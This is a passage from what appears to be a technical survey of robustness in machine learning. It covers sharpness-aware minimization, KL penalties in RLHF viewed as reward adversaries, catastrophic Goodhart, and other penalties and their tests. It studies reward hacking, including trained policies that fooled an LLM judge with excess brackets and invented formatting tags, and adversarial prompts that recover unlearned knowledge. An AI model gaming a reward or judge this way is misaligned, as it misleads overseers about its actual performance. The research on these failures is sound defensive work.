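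κ = ‖w‖₂² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ(x)‖₂²

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 for an even prediction and 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%. A confident model is therefore flat whether it is right or wrong. When Walter and colleagues followed an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier step by step, sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the model was confidently wrong.

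They also multiplied the final-layer weights by up to 50 without retraining. The loss stayed nearly constant for longer along the path of an attack, then rose abruptly. Ignoring bias terms, this scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so it flattens the loss without making misclassification harder to cause.

SAM does more than rescale a network, and it brings some robustness to input attacks. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear classifier with one reliable feature and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training with a radius of half the weak features' average value doubles the relative weight on the reliable feature. SAM with a small radius ε multiplies that relative weight by only about 1 + ⅔ε², an increase of about 0.7% when ε = 0.1.

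Their CIFAR-10 experiments show the same ranking. The attack was AutoAttack with an l2 radius of 32/255, a quarter of the radius used in adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 89.2% | 84.8% |

The paper reports both 47.8% and 57.8% accuracy under attack for a SAM radius of 0.3, so small differences between radii are not very reliable. SAM's advantage is that it doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but even weak adversarial training gives much more protection. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a radius of 16/255 gave 57.9% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 25.4% for SAM at a radius of 0.4, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only 2.2 points below that of ordinary training. Perturbing both inputs and weights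 during training raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 84.8% to 86.3%, so perturbing weights can improve adversarial training but doesn't replace it.

Input attacks on language models take the form of adversarial prompts. *SAUL* (2026), which also applies SAM to unlearning, warns that robustness to weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to these prompts. But Fan and colleagues found that adversarial prompts recovered much of the removed knowledge after standard unlearning and none after unlearning with SAM or random weight noise. Standard unlearning had barely changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, whereas unlearning with SAM or weight noise did change them.

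## KL penalties in reinforcement learning and errors in the reward

Training a language model on the wrong reward can make it go wrong even if nothing changes its inputs or weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions, and training makes actions that earn a high reward more likely. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model and an action is a whole response to a prompt.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the policy to score highly on it. This score is a proxy reward that differs from what people actually want, and training tends to find responses that exploit the difference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which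 the proxy reward kept rising during training while a more reliable score rose and then fell.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on departures from a reference policy π₀, typically the same model before this stage of training. For each prompt, training maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

E_π is the average over responses y drawn from the policy π, and r is the proxy reward. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same. If the policy always gives one response that had a probability of 1% under the reference, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A larger β means a weaker penalty, although many papers on language models use β for the penalty weight itself. The best policy has a simple form:

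π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(βr(y))

### An opponent who changes the rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this penalty equals the damage from an opponent who alters the rewards. The opponent subtracts Δr(y) from the reward of each response, and may choose any changes that satisfy

E_π₀[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1

They use convex duality, but a shorter argument gives the same result:

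1. For any changes Δr, the definition of the KL divergence gives E_π[βΔr] − KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π₀ exp(βΔr)/π)].
2. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the right side is at most log E_π₀[exp(βΔr)].
3. Rearranging gives E_π[Δr] ≤ (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) + (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βΔr)].
4. Inside the set, the last term is zero or negative, so the opponent can never take away more than the penalty.

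The opponent takes away exactly the penalty by choosing

Δr(y) = (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

With this choice, exp(βΔr) is the ratio π/π₀, whose average under π₀ is 1, so the change is in the set. For every policy, the penalized reward therefore exactly equals the worst-case reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1.1 and 0.8, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1.

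| Policy | Average reward | Opponent's changes to the two rewards | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.950 | 0, 0 | 0.950 |
| Best penalized: (0.574, 0.426) | 0.972 | −0.139, +0.161 | 0.961 |
| Always the first: (1, 0) | 1.100 | −0.693, unlimited increase | 0.407 |

Against the best policy, the opponent lowers the first reward and raises the second until both are 0.961. The policy then cannot gain by shifting probability between the two responses, as in the equilibrium of a two-player game. The last policy never gives the second response, so the opponent can raise that response's reward without limit, which lets it lower the first reward by almost log 2.

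The opponent must offset any reduction in reward with increases for other responses, but a given reduction requires smaller increases when the response is rare. The largest possible reduction for a single response is just under (1/β) log(1/π₀(y)). With β = 1, this is 0.69 for a response with a reference probability of one half and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. A KL penalty therefore guards against larger errors on responses that the reference policy seldom gives, which is sensible if the reward model was trained on that policy's responses.

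A stronger penalty, meaning a smaller β, gives the opponent a larger set of reward changes to choose from. As β approaches zero, the limit on the opponent becomes E_π₀[Δr] ≤ 0, so it can make any changes that don't lower the average reward of the reference policy. The only safe choice is then the reference policy. As β grows without limit, the opponent can no longer lower any reward, and the best policy always picks the highest-scoring response. At β = 10, the best policy in the example is (0.953, 0.047), and both responses have a reward of 1.036 after the opponent's changes.

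In a task with many steps, the opponent changes the rewards in every state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the worst-case opponent lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

### Entropy bonuses and changes to the environment

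Many reinforcement learning methods reward the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With K actions, the entropy is log K minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty to a uniform reference lead to the same best policy. The constant log K still changes the opponent. Eysenbach and Levine studied the entropy version, in which the limit is

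Σ_a exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

If the rewards are unchanged, this sum is K, so the original rewards are outside the set. The worst-case opponent can only raise rewards. In the two-response example, it raises both to 1.654 (0.961 + log 2). Eysenbach and Levine also concluded that a stronger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this odd conclusion to the lack of a reference policy, and they find the opposite with a KL penalty.

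Derman and colleagues started with a set of reward changes and derived the penalty from it. For KL, their set limits the change to each action's reward separately instead of making the actions share one limit. This set is smaller but has the same worst case. They also let the opponent change the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action. Protecting against those changes requires a separate penalty on the value function, which estimates future reward. This protection matters for a robot on an unfamiliar floor, but much less for a chatbot's single response, where each action simply adds a token to the text.

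### From reward changes to reward errors

The opponent is imaginary, but reward models do have errors. Let Δr(y) be the proxy reward of a response minus its true reward, so that a positive value is an overestimate. The inequality in step 3 holds for any Δr, inside the set or not, and it gives

true reward ≥ proxy reward − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) − (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βΔr)]

where both rewards are averages under π. The first two terms on the right are the training objective, and the last doesn't depend on the policy. Maximizing the KL-penalized proxy reward therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true reward.

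The bound's usefulness depends on its last term. If the reward model overrates every response by 0.5, the term is 0.5, but the error is harmless because it doesn't change the best policy. An error on a rare response can be worse. Suppose the reward model is right except for one exploit, which the reference policy produces once in a million responses. With β = 1, an overestimate of 10 makes the last term 0.02, one of 14 makes it 0.79, and one of 20 makes it 6.2. Doubling the penalty weight, to β = 0.5, reduces the 6.2 to 0.04.

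If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the last term is βσ²/2. Since the inequality holds for every β, we can choose the value that gives the tightest result:

average overestimate under π ≤ σ × √(2 KL(π‖π₀))

A policy at a divergence of 8 nats can therefore gain at most 4σ from such errors. This holds even if the errors are related to the true reward. But the bound only limits the loss and doesn't guarantee that training will make the policy better than the reference.

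### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If the overestimate is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, E_π₀[exp(βΔr)] is infinite for every positive β, so the bound gives no guarantee at any penalty strength. (Exponential tails are a borderline case. For errors with an exponential distribution and mean 1, the average is finite only if β is below 1, so only a strong enough penalty gives a guarantee.)

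An infinite bound doesn't prove that anything goes wrong, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. They build this policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t. Because each of these responses scores more than t, together they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose, and with heavy tails this shrinks to zero as t grows.

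Suppose the reference policy overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³, for t ≥ 1, and let c = 10. The last column gives the largest possible rise at the same divergence if the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before and after | KL divergence | Rise in average overestimate | Rise with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
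| 100 | 1 in a million, 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion, 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸, 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 |

The last policy behaves like the reference policy in 99.999% of its responses. If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, the two policies have the same true reward, but the last policy's proxy reward is 15 higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

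If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, they prove that the KL-penalized policy can reach any true reward, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and the penalty is weak enough. The reason is that exp(β × proxy) splits into exp(β × error) times exp(β × true reward), so the policy favours truly good responses exactly as it would without the error. (The argument needs the average of exp(βr) to be finite for every β, which rules out exponential tails.)

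The tails of real reward models are hard to measure because extreme scores are rare. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chatbot with the larger of the two. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while increasing the KL divergence from the chatbot by 13.35 nats. This is evidence for light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

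Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting for high proxy scores may not keep raising the true reward, because errors often depend on the true reward. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large random errors on mediocre responses (those with a true reward between −1 and 1) but none on the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of true reward. Extreme proxy scores still come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for them can't bring the true reward above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.) Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

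Training also might not find the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Once rare exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the policy can gain by making them more extreme and letting its ordinary responses get worse. Capping the proxy reward removes the heavy tail, but a capped reward can also be wrong. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

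### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀, so it barely registers a huge increase in the probability of a very rare response. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

For the three policies in the last table, it is about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for reweighted training examples also works for reweighted responses, and gives

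average overestimate under π ≤ average overestimate under π₀ + σ × √χ²(π‖π₀)

The χ² bound requires only that the reward error have a finite standard deviation σ under π₀, as it does for many heavy-tailed distributions. Training with a penalty of λχ² therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. This lower bound is the penalized reward minus a constant, which is the average overestimate under π₀ plus σ²/(4λ).

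Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared penalty for a different reason: they lack data. Their method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, to add this penalty to the KL penalty that DPO already contains. They measure how well the data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient, the average of π/π₀ under that policy. If the reference spreads its responses evenly over 100 options and a good policy always picks the same one, the coefficient is 100.

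With χPO, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy depends only on that policy's coefficient. For earlier methods, including DPO, it generally depends on the worst coefficient of any policy that training could choose, because a reward model can overrate any response missing from the data. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking results partly from the existing algorithms, not only from the shortage of data.

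A stricter option is to cap the ratio π/π₀ for every response. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that such a cap still yields a gain in true reward under heavy-tailed errors. With a cap of 20, a policy can at most concentrate on the 5% of responses with the largest errors. In the example with probability 1/t³, this limits the average overestimate to 4.1.

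Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. χPO won more often, by a wide margin when the regularization was weak or training ran longer. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage on the same task in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, where they trained a one-billion-parameter model with each method. As judged by a larger language model, χPO summaries beat human-written ones in 39.2% of cases, compared with 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for standard training with a KL penalty. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, χPO scored 92.8, DPO 95.0 and standard training 91.8.

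### Correcting the proxy instead of the policy

Wang and colleagues object that a KL penalty only restricts optimization of the same faulty proxy. The equivalence with a reward opponent partly answers this, since the penalty does correct the rewards. But the correction, (1/β) log(π/π₀), depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference. Two responses with the same score and the same reference probability get the same correction, even if people judged many responses like one of them and none like the other.

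A pessimistic reward model instead gives lower scores to responses whose reward the human comparisons leave uncertain. PET, a method by Xu and colleagues, repeats two steps. It samples 64 responses to each prompt and picks the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower the scores of the picked responses relative to those of the reference policy's responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. The uncertainty set therefore consists, roughly, of reward models that fit the comparisons well.

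They then trained policies on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows each policy's win rate against human-written summaries, followed by its KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy had a win rate of 25.6%.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
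| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty led to very poor results. For normally distributed errors, the bound on the average overestimate rises from 4.3σ at a divergence of 9.2 nats to 19.6σ at 192.6 nats. With the pessimistic model, the best policy was far from the reference, so a large divergence does not by itself indicate reward hacking, and a KL penalty can exclude good policies. However, the pessimistic model's 40.8% was hardly better than the ordinary model's 40.2% with a KL penalty. PET's gain was larger on the film reviews, where the true reward was known (98.3 against 91.8).

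Another approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an opponent change the distribution of scores for each response at a cost of τ per nat of KL divergence. The worst case is

effective reward = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where the average is over the reward models. This is the soft maximum from group reweighting with the sign reversed, so it is a soft minimum. It approaches the mean score for large τ and the lowest score for small τ. If the scores have a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Researchers had already used all three rules without this common derivation.

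Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 3, and the other two give it 0.

| Cost τ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −1.20 |

When the penalty on reweighting is small, the variance rule gives a value below every score in the group, which no reweighting of the ten models could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default for small groups, where the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The paper reports no experiments. If all ten models overrate a response, the opponent can't lower its score below the lowest of the ten by reweighting them, so the method can't correct an error that the models share.

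Wang and colleagues let the opponent choose scores that no reward model has given, within a Wasserstein ball around the reward model's scores for each prompt. In their main version, the opponent can change the average rewards by any amounts whose absolute values sum to at most δ. They found standard robust training against this opponent too cautious, so they minimize regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward after the opponent's change.

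For the rewards 1.1 and 0.8 with δ = 0.5, maximizing the worst-case reward gives the policy (0.5, 0.5), despite the difference in rewards. The opponent always lowers the reward of the more likely response, so the policy does best by making both equally likely. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives (0.8, 0.2), for which the opponent can cause a regret of at most 0.16, compared with 0.4 for the even policy.

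In the experiments, a second reward model scored the policies and was treated as the true standard. The regret method's score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms, and 0.79 for the worst-case reward method. Comparing peaks assumes that developers know when to stop training, but they can't tell this from the proxy reward.

### Gradient regularization compared with KL

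In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared norm of the objective's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Like SAM, this favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the objective. They argue that exploits often occur at narrow peaks of the proxy reward. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a proxy reward that changes sharply between them must be wrong somewhere.

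They tested the penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with a set of general instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred each model's response to a reference response. For each model size, they searched over strengths of each penalty and used the best one.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
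| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty's advantage over KL ranges from 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and it was larger on school mathematics problems judged by a small language model. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while the gradient penalty raised it to 56.2%. A policy that guards against reward errors gives up some reward when the proxy reward is already accurate.

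Reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, are hard to explain with the reward opponent. If training reached the best policy each time, i rounds would multiply the original reference by exp(βr) i times, the same result as one round with a penalty i times weaker. But in a summarization test, no single penalty strength matched the resets, which raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the course of training, because the gradient shrank late in each round and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

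The theory behind the gradient penalty is looser than the result for KL. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. It also doesn't define a set of reward errors that the policy is guaranteed to withstand. If the proxy reward has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, the penalty could steer training towards it, although Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen.

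### Privacy as a by-product

A KL penalty also limits how much any one person's data can affect a response. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the best KL-penalized policy has this property without added noise.

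The proof uses the formula for that policy. Suppose one record can change the estimated reward of any response by at most s. Then exp(βr) changes by a factor of at most exp(βs), and so does the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Together, these give

ε = 2βs

With β = 10 and s = 0.01, ε is 0.2, so no response becomes more than 1.22 times as likely. A stronger penalty gives more privacy. Without any penalty, a tiny change in the rewards could switch the policy from one response to another.

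This protection covers changes to the data before training, whereas the reward opponent acts after the policy is fixed. It also covers only one response. If an attacker collects 100 responses, the simplest guarantee weakens to 100ε, which is 20 in the example and practically worthless. The result for RLHF assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the comparisons cover every direction of those features. In its main form, it protects only the human judgments, not the prompts and responses. Training must also come close to the exact best policy, which is hard to verify for a language model.

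## Tests on attacks and distribution shifts

If a penalty is equivalent to training against an uncertainty set, it should help most against changes inside that set. Researchers have tested this by comparing several penalties under one attack and by exposing one trained model to changes inside and outside the penalty's set.

### Spam filters and PDF malware

The prediction is most precise for linear classifiers, where the dual norm picks out one penalty for each kind of attack. Demontis and colleagues tested it on support vector machines that differed only in their penalty. Three used the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm of the weights. A fourth used an elastic net, and a fifth used a new "octagonal" penalty:

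(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The l-infinity norm is the right penalty against l1 attacks, but it sets almost no weights to zero, which makes the classifier slower on small devices. The octagonal penalty sets more weights to zero but makes the classifier somewhat less secure.

The classifiers had three tasks:

- **Spam.** The features recorded whether each of 200 words appeared in an email, and the attacker added or removed a few words.
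- **PDF malware.** The features counted 114 keywords in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the malicious code.
- **Handwritten digits.** The attacker altered a 9 until the classifier read it as an 8.

Each task had 500 training and 500 test examples, and the attacker knew the classifier completely. On spam and malware, detection fell most slowly with the l-infinity penalty, as duality predicts for attacks that change few features. The octagonal penalty was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. The digit comparison shows a single image, so it is only an illustration, but there the l-infinity and octagonal penalties were more robust to an l1 attack, and the l2 and elastic-net penalties to an l2 attack.

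The tuning may have contributed to these results. Demontis and colleagues chose each penalty's strength to maximize a sum of accuracy, evenness of the weights and number of zero weights, so they selected partly for security. Evenness was also a poor guide to security on the malware task, where the octagonal classifier had less even weights than the l2 classifier but was more secure. An attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only those with negative weights, so a large positive weight does no harm. The true uncertainty set was the part of the l1 ball in which no feature decreases.

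### From penalty strength to radius

The l-infinity classifier minimizes ‖w‖∞ + C × (total hinge loss). Dividing by C gives

total hinge loss + (1/C)‖w‖∞

If the classes are not separable, Xu and colleagues' equivalence implies that this penalty guards against l1 changes that total at most 1/C across the training set. With C = 1, the opponent can change one word in one of the 500 emails, an average of 0.002 words per email. With C = 0.01, the average is 0.2 words.

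Suppose a spammer changes five words in every message. Defending against this on all 250 spam emails in the training set requires a budget of 1,250 word changes, or C = 0.0008. At that strength, the penalty sets every weight to zero unless the average spam email and the average legitimate email differ by more than five words. Someone who tunes C mainly for accuracy is unlikely to choose a value that low.

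Attacks that change several words per email are therefore probably the kind of perturbation the uncertainty set covers, but far larger than its radius allows. The norm still ranked the classifiers correctly, because the dual norm of the weights determines how far an attack of any given size can move a linear score. The choice of norm can therefore matter even when the radius is too small to guarantee anything.

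### Attacks under another norm

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 existing robust image classifiers under four norms. Two of them are ResNet-18 networks from the same developers, one trained against l-infinity changes and the other against l2 changes. The table shows the accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 of these two networks and of one that other researchers trained against l1 changes.

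| Trained against | l1 attack, radius 12 | l2 attack, radius 0.5 | l-infinity attack, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| l2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| l1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |

Under each attack, the network trained against it was the most accurate of the three. One way to test whether the uncertainty sets also predict the other results is to find the largest radius at which every attack in another norm still lies inside the set used in training. An l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains every l1 change of size up to 0.5, but not every larger one, because the attacker could put all of a larger change on a single pixel value. A radius of 0.5 is 4% of the l1 radius in the test. The following shares assume that each network trained at the radius in its column.

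| Trained against | Share of l1 radius covered | Share of l2 radius covered | Share of l-infinity radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.3% | 6% | 100% |
| l2 | 4% | 100% | 29% |
| l1 | 100% | 43% | 12% |

The coverage shares rank the three networks correctly under l1 and l-infinity attacks. Under l2 attacks, they rank the l1 network ahead of the l-infinity network, although the l-infinity network did three points better. Coverage is therefore useful for predicting the order of the networks but of little use for predicting the size of the gaps between them. The l-infinity network kept 65.3% accuracy against l2 attacks even though its set fully covered only 6% of their radius.

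The clearest failures came from networks trained against l0 attacks, which limit how many values change but not by how much. One such network ranked first under l0 attacks, but its accuracy was 0.3% under l1 attacks, 7.4% under l2 and zero under l-infinity. These failures are expected, because an l0 set excludes any change that touches every pixel, however slight.

Enlarging the set to include all three norms seems to lower accuracy against each. A network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together had accuracies of 40.3%, 58.9% and 36.0% against them, respectively. Each was lower than the accuracy of the network trained on that attack alone, although these networks also differ in other ways.

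### Attacks beyond the training radius

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, kept the norm fixed and varied the radius. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five l-infinity radii and tested every network at all five with a 20-step attack.

| Training radius | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
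| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Robustness declines gradually beyond the edge of the set. Under attacks of 2/255, the network trained at 1/255 was only 2.5 points less accurate than the network trained at 2/255. Under attacks of 8/255, it had less than half the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255.

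Training at a large radius limits the loss under large attacks but lowers accuracy under small ones. Against attacks of 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 was 6.5 points less accurate than the network trained at 1/255, even though the 8/255 set includes those attacks.

Hou and Liu also trained a single network that takes the radius as an extra input. On this dataset it beat all five networks at every radius above zero. But the user has to set that input to the expected attack strength, and a larger version did worse than a specialist on Tiny ImageNet, with 21.8% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 39.6%.

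Fixed-radius rankings can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places.

Adversarial training on inputs doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the weights, which lie outside its uncertainty set. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an image classifier and then set 5% of its weights to zero. Zeroing randomly chosen weights reduced accuracy under input attacks from 43.6% to 39.5%. Zeroing the weights with the largest gradients during adversarial training reduced it to 3.7%, and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.0% to 29.8%. The test didn't include an ordinarily trained network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training made the weights more or less fragile.

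### Three choices that define a robust method

Hanselle and colleagues compare methods with different kinds of uncertainty set by describing each method in terms of three choices. The first is the reference distribution, which is the data around which the changes occur. The second is the uncertainty set, which contains the permitted changes. The third is whether to train on the worst case in the set, as when preparing for a future shift, or on the best case, as when the training data may contain correctable errors.

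| Method | Reference distribution | Uncertainty set | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Training data | No changes | None |
| Gaussian noise | Data with noisy inputs | No further changes | None |
| Mixup | Blended examples | No further changes | None |
| Label smoothing | Data with softened labels | No further changes | None |
| Label relaxation | Training data | Changed labels | Best |
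| Adversarial training | Training data | Moved inputs | Worst |
| Group DRO | Training data | Resized groups | Worst |

Because the choices are separate, one training procedure can combine several methods. It first adds noise or blends examples, then attacks the inputs, then adjusts the labels, and then reweights the losses. Hanselle and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five methods: noise, mixup, adversarial training, label smoothing and reweighting of individual examples. They tried the same number of settings for each combination.

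The table gives error rates under distribution shift, after tuning picked one method or one combination. The tasks are the same as in the earlier comparison of noise and mixup: corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a reward model's shift from helpfulness to harmlessness.

| Task | Tuning data | Best single method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Clean images | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Images | Other kinds of corruption | 16.7% | 14.8% |
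| Images | The same kind of corruption | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Reward model | Helpfulness | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Reward model | Harmlessness | 38.6% | 32.1% |

The choice of tuning data mattered more than the option to combine methods. Adversarial training alone, tuned on clean images, had an error of 19.5% on the corrupted images. Choosing the method on clean images too would have raised the error to 24.4%, because adversarial training didn't look best there. The reward model has the same problem, since Gaussian noise alone would have given 38.8%.

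The failure was worst for noisy images. Over three runs, the combinations chosen on clean images misclassified between 36% and 49% of noisy images. Combinations chosen on blurred, weather-affected and digitally altered images misclassified 20% to 24%, and those chosen on noisy images about 14%. Choosing combinations on shifted images therefore helps a lot, even if the shift isn't the exact one the model will face.

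The best method also depended on the metric. When the methods were tuned only on ordinary data, mixup was the best calibrated on both tasks but did not have the lowest error on either. On images, the lowest error came from combining mixup, adversarial training and label smoothing, and adding the other two methods did not lower it further.

### Why small radii can help against large corruptions

Before testing combinations, Hanselle and colleagues tried each method alone over a wide range of strengths and used validation data to decide which strengths to keep. On images, they kept only ranges at the weak end, because strong settings lowered validation accuracy on balance.

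The largest radius they kept for adversarial training was 0.0075 times the median distance between two training images. That distance is 91.84 after normalization, so the radius is 0.69. Normalization divides pixel values by roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so the radius is about 0.14 to 0.17 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, around a third of the l2 radius in Scionis and colleagues' tests.

Corruptions move images much farther. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves an image with 3,072 values by 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, at least 16 times the largest radius. Corrupted images therefore lie far outside the uncertainty set, yet adversarial training reduced the error on 15 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

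For noise, this is probably because the changes are random rather than chosen by an opponent. In a linear model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves the score by 0.05‖w‖₂, while an opponent limited to a radius of 0.15 can move it by 0.15‖w‖₂. The noisy image is outside the ball, but the noise usually does less harm than the worst change inside it. How much a corruption moves the output is therefore a better predictor of harm than whether the corrupted image lies in the set, which can give the wrong prediction.

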